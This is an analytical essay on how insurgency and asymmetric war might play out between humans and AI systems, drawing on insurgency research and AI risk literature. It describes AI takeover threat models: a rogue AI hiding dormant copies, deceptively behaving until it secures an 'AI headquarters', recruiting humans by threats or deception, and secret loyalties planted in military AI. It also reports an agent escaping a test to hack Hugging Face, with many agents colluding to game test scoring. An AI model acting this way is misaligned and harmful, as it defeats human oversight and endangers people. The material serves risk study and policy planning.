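# Insurgency and asymmetric conflict between humans and AI systems

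## What a war between people and AI systems would be

An insurgency is an organised armed struggle by a weaker group against whoever governs a territory. Insurgents mostly avoid open battle, which would destroy them, and instead hide, attack small targets and try to outlast the stronger army. Insurgency is one form of asymmetric conflict, in which one side is so much stronger materially that the two sides fight in different ways. Until now, both sides have been made up of people. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of how this kind of war would change if one side were mostly machines.

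An AI-dominated force is an army or police service in which AI systems do most of the sensing, planning and fighting, whether a human or an AI commands it. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against its developers' intentions. Living off-grid means living without network connections, mains power, digital payments or official records, which can all leave data that a machine could use to find someone.

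The US Army's 2006 manual defined an insurgency as an organised movement that aims to overthrow a constituted government through subversion and armed conflict. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the next edition dropped the aim of overthrow and required only the organised use of subversion and violence to seize, nullify or challenge political control of a region. This broader definition suits AI better. A rogue AI that took over power stations would be challenging control of a region whether or not it aimed to replace the government. People resisting an AI in power would be insurgents even if nobody had ever formally made that AI the government.

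People who argue about "humans against AI" often have different wars in mind. In one, a rogue AI spreads through computer networks while governments still stand, so the AI is the insurgent. In another, a human ruler keeps power with a largely automated army and surveillance system. In a third, an AI already governs, and people are the insurgents. Advice that fits one of these wars can be useless in another. Cutting off the internet might weaken a rogue AI that depends on the network, but a dictator with automated police might also do it to isolate the people resisting him.

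### A rogue AI as the insurgent

In such a war, governments hold the territory, at least at first, and the AI hides on servers, most of which belong to others. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), an AI in this position depends on data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. It needs all five to function worldwide, but some of them may be enough for it to survive in one region.

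Governments need to find the copies and be sure they have found them all. An AI under containment might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start up again once the authorities relax, much as guerrillas return to a valley after the army has left. Governments also need to be willing to accept the harm their measures cause, because the harshest measures in Gruetzemacher's framework shut down power and production despite catastrophic damage to the population.

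Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The framework separates adversarial cases, where an AI sets out to undermine human control, from accidental ones, where people grow too dependent on AI or many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. Only adversarial cases can usefully be called insurgencies, because an accident involves no opponent who adapts to the response.

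RAND, an American policy research organisation, has rehearsed the adversarial kind with people who might have to deal with it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The four groups had 50 people in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

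In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar reports were coming in from around the world, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through machines worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

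In the first turn, the players' response depended almost entirely on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted forceful moves to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China and run a joint network defence with it at the same time. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the networks of critical infrastructure and military command, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

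Most of what they recommended has to exist before the crisis starts. They wanted a way to work with the companies that build the machines to shut down particular ones instead of everything. They wanted a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies, where most of the talent works. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and a written plan. They also wanted ways to strike back at the AI, ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. RAND uses the term "hunter/killer AI" for a proposed program that would find a rogue AI on computers and remove it.

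Players discussed the public in only two of the four runs. Some thought the government might encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others answered that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response and make the damage worse, but neither group settled the question.

Four two-hour games show what informed people worry about, but not what would work. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but some of that pessimism came from the scenario itself, because the designers had written the AI's worldwide spread into it. The finding about attribution looks better supported, because something like it has since happened.

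The nearest real event to such a war came in July 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from a confined security test onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to it only after noticing unusual activity on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the incident a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It probably doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition of loss of control.

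People could also mistake ordinary failures for an attack by an AI system. In November 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's belief that superintelligence could be behind a run of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others. Mullin was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the explanations so far are a capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

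The human side also needs a way to talk in private. Players in one of the RAND runs pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, compares the result to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the enemy's pawns. The player who sees everything can stop guessing and think several moves ahead. This is an extreme form of the guerrilla's old advantage of watching an enemy while staying hidden. As a modest remedy, the post proposes secure rooms and channels for the people who make the key decisions, so that the AI has to prepare for several possible plans.

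### A human ruler with an automated army

Here the AI is equipment. The ruler holds the territory with an AI-dominated force, and the people who resist do the hiding.

The ruler needs obedient machines and the electricity, spare parts and technicians that keep them running, but has much less need for soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. The resisters need to avoid detection and need other people to feed and shelter them. They have a human opponent, which people fighting an AI government may not have. A ruler has rivals, can be frightened or accept a deal, and will eventually die. This war is also the least speculative of the three, because it can happen without any AI forming aims of its own.

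In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a human ruler commands the AI systems or takes orders from them, so resisters might put pressure on the wrong party. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now writes about AI risk, suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could secure their first territory by making a deal with a government, or could gain the cooperation of political leaders through threats. Most of what follows also comes from that work.

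### An AI that already governs

In this war the AI holds the territory and people hide, perhaps off-grid, though an AI might still find them there. The AI needs the infrastructure on Gruetzemacher's list and enough robots or cooperative humans to maintain it. People need concealment, food, some way to communicate that the AI can't read, and a weakness to exploit.

Karnofsky's argument is about how humans could end up in this position. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and two of those three outcomes leave people alive to resist. He thinks the danger remains even if AI systems are only about as capable as people, whereas earlier writers had relied on a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody has thought of. His reasoning rests mostly on how many AI systems there could be. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than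 running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can already run a great many copies. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and supposing that such a system arrives around 2036, he estimates that the same hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He says a later date would make the numbers larger, so an earlier one would presumably make them smaller. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

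Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AI systems by unplugging their servers, so his argument depends on an "AI headquarters", a property where the systems can run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent the property in their own names, and the AI systems could recruit them through deception, threats or promises of better treatment later. Until they have a headquarters, the AI systems mostly behave, much as a population before a revolution avoids small, doomed uprisings and waits for a real chance. On this account, the AI systems take power through an insurgency and face human insurgents only afterwards.

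Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems would act together. The Hugging Face incident offers slight support for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 originally separate agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). But the agents were trying to manipulate the scoring of a test, not pursuing a common plan against humanity, and METR's records were incomplete. If AI systems did not all act together, some would fight on the human side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* argues that the outcome depends critically on whether some do. A superintelligence that faced only humans could wait and turn them against each other, but the result is less clear if it faced rival AI systems.

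A rogue AI with a hidden headquarters would also still be far from able to govern. If Gruetzemacher is right about infrastructure, it might survive in one region on a fraction of what it would need to operate worldwide. To govern, it would have to keep data centres, networks, robots, factories and power running at the same time, and the people who run most of them today would have to keep working or be replaced by machines. Karnofsky answers that humans will probably have done much of this already, by putting AI throughout the economy because it is profitable.

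Even if Karnofsky is right about the outcome, the people on the losing side might never see a war. An AI that was gathering money and influence could give a useful-sounding reason for every step, and a well-meaning AI might take many of the same steps early on, so its conduct would not reveal its aims. Officials who shut down a helpful system would cause certain harm to prevent harm that might never come, and they would look foolish if they were wrong. People would also not decide as a single group, because some company, party or government would be profiting from the AI and would defend it. They would then have lost when attempts to dislodge the AI began to fail, perhaps years before most of them noticed anything.

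However, pretence is slow, and an AI that could win openly has little reason to spend a decade winning people over. The RAND scenario, which begins with 26 deaths, assumes that it wouldn't. An AI takeover would also be bad for nearly everyone, which gives people a stronger motive to unite than they have in most civil wars, provided they recognise it. The claim that nobody would notice a takeover seems most plausible for an AI only slightly ahead of its human opponents, because it would need the time, and least plausible for one that is far ahead. If people didn't notice, any human insurgency would suffer, because they would see no reason to join it.

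Zweibelson (2023), writing in a Marine Corps University journal, goes further and doubts whether "war" is the right word, because humans have so far created and defined war, and a superintelligent machine might conceive of it in ways that humans can't grasp. The caution is fair but hard to apply in planning.

Hardly anyone has written about human insurgency against an AI. Gruetzemacher finds very little work even on containing AI systems that have already escaped control, and the framework offers ways to prevent cases where regaining control is impossible, but no plan for responding to them. It also notes that such cases need not end in extinction, and the survivors would be the insurgents. One of the few direct treatments is *The Sun is Setting* (2025), a short story in Small Wars Journal by Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare. Its heroes rebuild the traditional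 parts of a resistance movement in digital form and blind a surveillance post with the help of a disillusioned maintenance worker and a back door left by the system's designers. Both the worker and the back door are generous assumptions, and much of the question is whether an AI would still need people to maintain it. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and the largest body of it comes from wars between humans.

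## When weaker sides have beaten stronger armies

Materially weaker sides usually lose, but less often than the balance of forces would suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share of wins rose over the two centuries. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the stronger side's domestic politics, how the two sides' strategies interact, and how much an army knows about the people it is trying to control.

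### Why stronger powers give up

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war in 1946, nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold it, and half a million Americans later failed in Vietnam too. Both defeated armies were far larger than the one that had held Indochina, so a shortage of troops can't explain their defeats.

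Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, starts from the fact that the Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States. However many soldiers they killed, the stronger power could always raise more, so they could win only if it decided to stop. Its leaders could stop because their country's survival was not at stake. For the insurgents, who faced occupation, the war was total. The army takes priority over everything else in a total war, but in a limited one generals have to compete for money with welfare programmes and rival ministries. As losses and spending mount without an obvious threat to justify them, more people at home ask what the war is for, conscripts become less willing to die in it, and the quarrel over the war does further political damage. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The insurgents need only stay undefeated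 and keep inflicting losses.

On this view, a battle matters mainly for its effect on politics in the stronger country. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of France's forces in Indochina, but after it the French government could no longer send more. The French army broke the rebel network in Algiers, partly by torture. The rebels never regained the military initiative, but the torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and France left Algeria. The communists suffered more deaths than their opponents in the Tet offensive of 1968, but the US government then refused its generals another 200,000 men. Even at its peak, the American force was only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population.

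Insurgents can also exploit a dilemma that Mack takes from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap. If an army spreads out to control territory, it is thin enough to attack, but if it concentrates, it leaves other places unguarded. Sending more troops would solve this military problem but increase opposition at home, while withdrawing some would reduce that opposition but make the military problem worse.

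Mack's argument implies that insurgents will struggle against an enemy that has nowhere to retreat to. His main example is a settler population, such as the white Rhodesians, who stood to lose everything if they gave up power. Settlers may be harder to beat than the empire behind them, even if they are far weaker, because they disagree only about how to fight. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 for a related reason. Its leaders feared that a successful revolt would spread through Eastern Europe and eventually into the Soviet Union, even though neither country could invade it.

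Mack doubts that dictatorships are immune to political opposition at home during a war. They can silence a public that is tired of war, but members of the ruling elite also fight over resources. Portugal's government tolerated no popular opposition to its wars in Africa, but its younger technocrats wanted closer ties with Europe and knew that this required ending the wars. A coup overthrew the regime in the spring of 1974, just after Mack had finished the article.

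Mack compared cases and ran no statistical test, which he thought pointless with so few wars of this type. Most of his cases are wars that the insurgents won, and he observes that every one of them divided the stronger side at home. Testing whether division causes defeat would also require counting the wars that the stronger side won even though it was divided. His article includes one such war, the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain defeated two small republics in southern Africa despite real opposition at home.

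Arreguín-Toft adds that great powers are bad at recognising when they have little at stake. Britain fought the Boers because it had persuaded itself that its empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the Cape on subduing the two republics inland. American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam. He also points out that if a gap in power produced a gap in resolve, then for a gap of the same size, weaker sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950, but they didn't.

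### Answering force with evasion

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight by attacking its armed forces, while an indirect strategy targets its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. If both sides choose the same approach, the weaker one has no protection from the other's superior power and should lose quickly. If they choose different approaches, much of that power is wasted and the war drags on. Delay hurts the stronger side more, because its leaders promised a quick victory and must now either escalate or look incompetent.

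The data fit this well at first sight. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, and the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they took different ones. Wars lasted 2.69 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.86 when they differed. Even among weaker sides with no outside support, those whose approach differed from the enemy's were three times as likely to win.

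Vietnam contained several of these contests at once. The Americans and their allies had an advantage of about 53 to 1 on his measure, even after he halved their strength to allow for commitments elsewhere. In pitched battles they destroyed North Vietnamese units so consistently that the North put more effort into guerrilla war. Against the guerrillas, the Americans kept searching for enemy units to destroy and relied heavily on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians, and the balance slowly shifted towards the guerrillas. The roles were reversed in the bombing of North Vietnam, where the Americans tried to break the North's will and failed, while the North defended itself directly with fighters and missiles.

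Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply that the two sides took different approaches in only about 22 of 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those, but it also won about 36 of the other 148, where he expects it to lose. A mismatch of strategies therefore greatly improves a weak side's chances, but most of the weak side's wins need another explanation. These wins include stalemates and unfinished wars, which he counts as failures for the stronger side.

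One of his coding rules makes the result look better than it should. He classes a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A visibly failing campaign is therefore more likely to be classed as barbarism, which he expects to fail.

Arreguín-Toft expects a stronger side to win when it answers guerrillas with barbarism, because guerrillas depend on a sanctuary and on a population that feeds them, informs them and replaces their dead, and the stronger side can destroy both. In the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, Russian columns made no headway in the beech forests of Chechnya until the army cut down thousands of trees and brought heavy artillery within range of the mountain strongholds. In southern Africa, the British put Boer civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000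 women and children died.

Guerrillas can't defend fixed places, so they leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach and bet on the enemy's restraint. When the Boer commanders met in March 1900 to decide whether to surrender, they were closely divided, and their faith in British civility tipped them towards guerrilla war.

### Armies that lose touch with local people

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, object that Arreguín-Toft mixes guerrilla wars with conventional ones and doesn't control for other differences between the armies. Their dataset contains only insurgencies, 286 between 1800 and 2005. Each involved a guerrilla strategy and at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. They count a war as a win for the government if it destroyed the insurgents or conceded nothing, a draw if it conceded part of what the insurgents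 wanted, and a loss if it conceded nearly everything. Before the First World War, great powers won 81 per cent of these wars and other states 80 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

One explanation for why stronger armies lose to weaker opponents is that the way modern armies are built isolates them from the local population. Until the First World War, armies got most of their supplies from the people around them, by paying, requisitioning or looting. Soldiers who had to find food, water and fodder every day learned who held power locally, who hated whom, and how to talk to them. Most soldiers were also infantry, so an army could keep large numbers of men among the population. Armies then adopted tanks, trucks and aircraft, which needed fuel and spare parts that villages couldn't provide. These supplies came from home to large, isolated bases, where many soldiers now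 operated and repaired machines and had little reason to speak to local people.

Lyall and Wilson argue that an army like this suffers from "information starvation". It can't tell insurgents from bystanders, so it punishes both. Once innocence no longer protects people, some of them decide they are safer with the insurgents. The older armies were often brutal, but they were better at telling who the insurgents were.

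To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles, using figures from the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four groups. Between 1918 and 2005, the government's expected chance of winning was 50 per cent lower in the most mechanised group than in the least, after allowing for regime type, national power, terrain, distance, outside support and foreign occupation. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 89 per cent, so the most mechanised armies fairly clearly did worse, but how much worse is uncertain. The result held when they compared wars within the same decade, so decolonisation or some other trend of the time is less likely to explain it.

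They also found that, since 1945, governments that deployed more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 times out of 32, while governments that didn't won 41 times out of 103. The difference is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the vehicle counts, since a government may send helicopters because it is already in trouble. The vehicle counts avoid that problem because they were taken before each war began, but they describe a country's whole army, not just the part that fought the insurgents.

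Statistics of this kind can't show whether ignorance caused the defeats, so Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanised unit in the US Army, and the 101st Air Assault Division was one of the least mechanised.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
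| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296, mostly unarmoured | 1,690 tanks and armoured vehicles |
| Soldiers per vehicle | about 68 | about 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |

The patrol figure for the 4th Division covers a larger task force of 35,000, so the gap in patrolling between the two divisions is wider than the raw figures show. Between 40 and 90 of the 101st's daily patrols went out with Iraqi forces, who knew the language. A soldier from the 101st remarked that one can't make eye contact from a vehicle at 20 or 30 miles an hour. The division also built formal ties with tribal leaders and gave out the number of an anonymous tip line. The 4th Division tried to impress people with displays of armour, measured its progress in firefights and enemy casualties, and remained largely unaware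 of the insurgency growing around it in the summer of 2003.

Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. They relied on declassified papers from the 101st, a survey of 25 soldiers and marines, and the experience of one of them as a division's chief of plans in Iraq. The 4th Division was also assigned Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, though the 101st had to deal with 110,000 demobilised soldiers and a feud among the Kurds. The 101st, the more successful division, had 161 helicopters to the 4th Division's 96. The article's statistical analysis treats helicopters as a sign of mechanisation, and by that measure the 101st was the more mechanised of the two.

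### Whether the machines were to blame

Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, and Jacob Walden found that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot between 2004 and 2008, and probably spared hundreds of lives. They used monthly data on which American and British battalions were in each district. Their result is the opposite of what we would expect if mechanised armies couldn't tell insurgents from bystanders. Van Wie and Walden suggest that a crew behind armour has time to check what it is shooting at, a commander who can confirm the target, and a steadier gun, whereas soldiers in the open fire back at once and may have to call in artillery. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, examined many conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed.

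These results weaken one step in Lyall and Wilson's argument, the claim that ignorance leads to indiscriminate killing. An army that rarely shoots the wrong people could still lose because it never finds the insurgents. *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Caverley and Sechser, 2017) gives Lyall and Wilson some support by linking mechanisation with longer civil wars.

The more serious challenge comes from the Iraqi city of Ramadi. Insurgents mostly controlled it and were attacking close to 100 times a day when an American armoured brigade arrived in 2006. The brigade used its tanks to clear them out, then sent more patrols out on foot and set up 12 outposts around the city to protect residents, who helped it find the remaining insurgents. Violence fell steadily over the brigade's nine months there. Van Wie concludes that how commanders use their troops matters more than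 how many vehicles they have.

Ramadi is only one city, and Lyall and Wilson could fairly reply that most mechanised armies have too few infantry to copy what was done there. But the two accounts mostly agree. In both, the army did well once its soldiers lived among civilians and learned from them, and vehicles did harm where they prevented this. The lesson for a weaker side is that insurgents gain when the enemy can't learn who they are, not simply when it uses machines. Until now, armies have identified insurgents mostly with information from people.

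### Outside help, and how often insurgents lose

In Lyall and Wilson's data, foreign help for insurgents mattered more than mechanisation. They looked at two kinds: military or economic aid, and refuge in a neighbouring country. Between 1918 and 2005, a government's expected chance of winning was 87 per cent lower against insurgents who had both than against those who had neither. For wars since 1945, it was 68 per cent lower. Foreign occupiers had a 59 per cent lower chance of winning, which fits Mack's view that occupation unites people who would otherwise be quarrelling. In collections of case studies for RAND, Connable and Libicki (2010) and Paul and colleagues (2013) also give great weight to outside support, sanctuary and supply.

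Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that rough terrain helps insurgents, but they measured roughness by altitude, which would miss a swamp, a lowland jungle or a city. Mack had already noted that urban guerrillas hide in crowds. A border can also protect insurgents better than a mountain can, because an army that crosses it in pursuit risks another war.

The same figures can make insurgents look more successful than they are. Governments have won fewer than half of these wars since 1918, but the rest include every war in which the insurgents settled for a few seats in parliament or some regional autonomy. *Does Warfare Matter*, by Balcells and Kalyvas, compares civil wars by how the two sides fought them and finds that irregular wars last longer than others and tend to end in the government's favour. Most insurgents need to last a long time to win, as Mack and Arreguín-Toft both argue, but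 many do so and still lose.

The datasets also leave out the movements that fail soonest. A group that police break up after fifty deaths falls short of Lyall and Wilson's threshold of 1,000. They admit that they have surely undercounted nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially where a government wiped out both the insurgents and their society. Counting every attempt at armed resistance would almost certainly make the insurgents' record look worse.

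Conditions in the middle of the twentieth century may also have been unusually favorable to insurgents. According to *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), also by Kalyvas and Balcells, most civil wars that began during the Cold War were insurgencies, and most that began later were not. They attribute the change to the way international politics alters the relative strength of states and rebels, and conclude that insurgency is not possible everywhere or at all times. Many of the famous victories come from those decades. The Vietnamese had Chinese and Soviet support, and a movement that copied their methods without similar support would be copying only part of what they did.

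### Why civilians inform

An army needs local people to point out the insurgents hidden among them. Lyall and Wilson take their account of this from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who calls separating insurgents from everyone else the "identification problem". In explaining why people inform, Kalyvas gives more weight to which side controls the place where they live than to which side they dislike. People tend to cooperate with the side in control, and their allegiance often follows.

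Whether villagers inform on guerrillas depends mostly on their safety, since an informer still has to live in the village the next night. Informing may be worth the risk if the army stays, but silence is safer if it returns to base, whatever the villager thinks of the guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson note that in Vietnam, hamlets under the constant protection of light infantry were routinely judged more politically reliable than similar hamlets guarded by mechanised troops. In Iraq, officers of the 101st Airborne Division noticed that they received much less information towards the end of their tour. Iraqis could see that the division was about to leave, didn't yet trust its replacement, and cut ties before it left.

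How an army punishes people matters for the same reason. Kalyvas calls violence selective when it falls on people the army has identified as guilty, whatever its scale. Selective violence gives everyone else a reason to stay out of trouble. If an army punishes a whole village for an ambush, staying out of trouble no longer keeps people safe, and the guerrillas may at least offer protection. Insurgents sometimes deliberately provoke such reprisals in places they don't yet control.

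Anything that makes informing safer should therefore hurt insurgents. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that mobile phone coverage in Iraq was associated with less insurgent violence. Phones help insurgents coordinate, but they also let residents report a neighbour without being seen walking up to an army post. The 101st's tip line served the same purpose. The civilian silence that insurgents rely on therefore often reflects less loyalty than it appears to. Some people stay silent out of fear or caution, and they can quickly start talking once it is safer to do so.

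### The conditions for success

No single study tests all of these explanations together, and they don't all do the same work. Hiding places, outside help and civilian silence keep insurgents alive. The stronger side's limited will is what can turn survival into victory, and without it a movement may survive for decades and gain nothing. In wars between humans, a weaker side has had a realistic chance when most of the following were true:

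- The stronger side could stop fighting without losing its own country or its hold on power, and voters, conscripts or rivals within the elite could push it to stop.
- The insurgents had somewhere to hide, whether in forests, in a crowded city or across a border, and the enemy was unable or unwilling to destroy the hiding place along with the people in it.
- A foreign state supplied them or let them use its territory.
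- Civilians who knew who the insurgents were kept quiet, out of sympathy, out of fear, or because the army couldn't protect them if they talked.

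## What changes when the stronger side is made of machines

Stronger armies that lost to insurgents in the past lost mostly for human reasons. Voters grew tired of the deaths, conscripts lost the will to fight, and officers couldn't tell which villagers were insurgents. An AI-dominated force has fewer people, so some of these weaknesses shrink. How much they shrink depends partly on whether a human still commands the machines.

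It can be hard to tell from the battlefield whether an AI is in charge. Zweibelson describes three positions a human can have. A human "in the loop" approves every significant action. A human "on the loop" watches a machine that acts by itself and can interrupt it. A human "off the loop" can't supervise the machine because it acts too fast. A human dictator could order a war in which nobody is in the loop for any particular killing, so the lack of human approval for each killing doesn't prove that an AI is in charge.

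### Casualties and war-weariness

In Mack's account, opposition at home grows as a war uses up conscripts and money. A foreign power that sends machines still spends the money, but far fewer of its citizens die. Insurgents might destroy a thousand drones without killing any of them, and such a loss seems unlikely to change a country's politics as the defeat at Dien Bien Phu changed France's.

Much then depends on how cheap the machines become. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. Running 100,000 robots continuously for a year would cost about $16 billion at the first price and less than $0.9 billion at the second, not counting weapons or combat losses. At the lower price, a rich country could fight for decades with little argument over the budget.

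A ruler fighting at home was never likely to give up because of casualties, since he would lose everything if he lost the war. But he depended on other people who could stop him, such as the officers who overthrew Portugal's regime in 1974. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and argue that advanced AI could replace all of them. If it did, few people around a ruler could force an end to the war.

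An AI in command would have no voters or conscripts. It might still withdraw if holding a region took more resources than the region was worth to it, but that would depend on its aims, which people may not know. It could also keep copies of itself elsewhere, so losing a region would not necessarily threaten its survival. In this respect it might be easier to drive out than Mack's settlers, who had nowhere else to go.

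Weariness may instead grow among the insurgents, who would suffer nearly all the deaths. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares autonomous weapons with the elephants that ancient armies used. Alexander's infantry faced 200 elephants at the Hydaspes in 326 BC, and later threatened mutiny rather than face more. Feldman and colleagues expect fast, precise machines to produce a similar sense of futility, though perhaps only in unprepared opponents.

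### Soldiers who refuse orders

Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. An army of machines trained to obey one person would remove this check. Strikes would also lose their force if the ruler could replace the strikers with AI systems. Eventually, he could replace even the supporters who had helped him take power.

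They don't expect military AI to be this obedient by default, because many people would scrutinise it. They worry more about haste. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

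Machines could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, because a robot trained to put the law first has no family or pension that a ruler could threaten. But it would usually know less than a soldier about what was happening around it, and Davidson and colleagues note that people could feed it false reports about recent events. A ruler might get such robots to carry out a massacre by convincing them that it was a lawful response to an invasion.

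Insurgents can win over a human army one garrison at a time, since one may change sides while the next stays loyal. Copies of a single AI model are more likely to respond to the same order in the same way, so an automated army might defect all at once or not at all. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could cause such a defection by building in a secret loyalty, which the compromised systems could pass on to later systems they help design. The army would then obey the company head rather than the ruler or the insurgents. In 2025 the researchers thought this would still be very hard to do unnoticed with a prominent AI system, because the deception that developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover.

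Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. This would also make it possible again for part of the army to refuse an order that the rest obeys.

An AI commander's human collaborators could defect. Other AI systems might too, but insurgents would have no obvious way to win them over. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't join the attack, but not joining is much less than siding with humans.

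### Restraint towards civilians

Guerrillas who leave their families within the enemy's reach, as the Boers did, are relying on the enemy's restraint. Armies have held back because some soldiers wouldn't kill civilians, people at home or abroad might object, and rulers needed survivors to work and pay taxes.

Automation removes the first of these reasons, but it doesn't have to make an army more brutal. Van Wie and Walden suggested that armoured units killed fewer civilians in Iraq partly because crews behind armour had time to check their targets. An expendable machine could wait even longer, and could hold its fire until someone shot at it. A human commander who wanted restraint could therefore get more of it from machines than from frightened soldiers, but there would also be no soldiers to stop a commander who wanted a massacre.

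The ruler's need for workers would fade more slowly, as AI took over more of the economy. A ruler loses less by emptying a rebellious district when machines grow the food and run the factories. Insurgents could lose the protection this need gave them even if nothing changed on the battlefield.

An AI commander would need people only for work that its machines couldn't do. It might keep some concern for human life from its training, but people would have little reason to count on this if it had already taken power by force.

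Machines can also kill civilians by mistake when conditions differ from those they were trained for. Drones in a swarm that has lost communication might attack each other or targets that nobody had chosen. Feldman and colleagues compare such a swarm to the elephants of Darius, which lost their handlers in a battle against Alexander in 331 BC and lashed out in all directions.

### Outside sponsors

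Past insurgents gained a great deal from foreign aid and refuge across a border, and insurgents fighting a human ruler might keep both. A rival state could send drones and AI systems as well as rifles, and a border would still protect insurgents if pursuing them across it risked a wider war. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over all the others. If a ruler seized power in that country, perhaps no foreign government would dare to shelter his opponents.

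The outside help available to a human resistance would depend on how much territory the AI governed. If it held only one region, neighbouring governments would have an unusually strong reason to help, because the AI could take them over next. If it governed everywhere, the only powerful ally left might be another AI with aims of its own.

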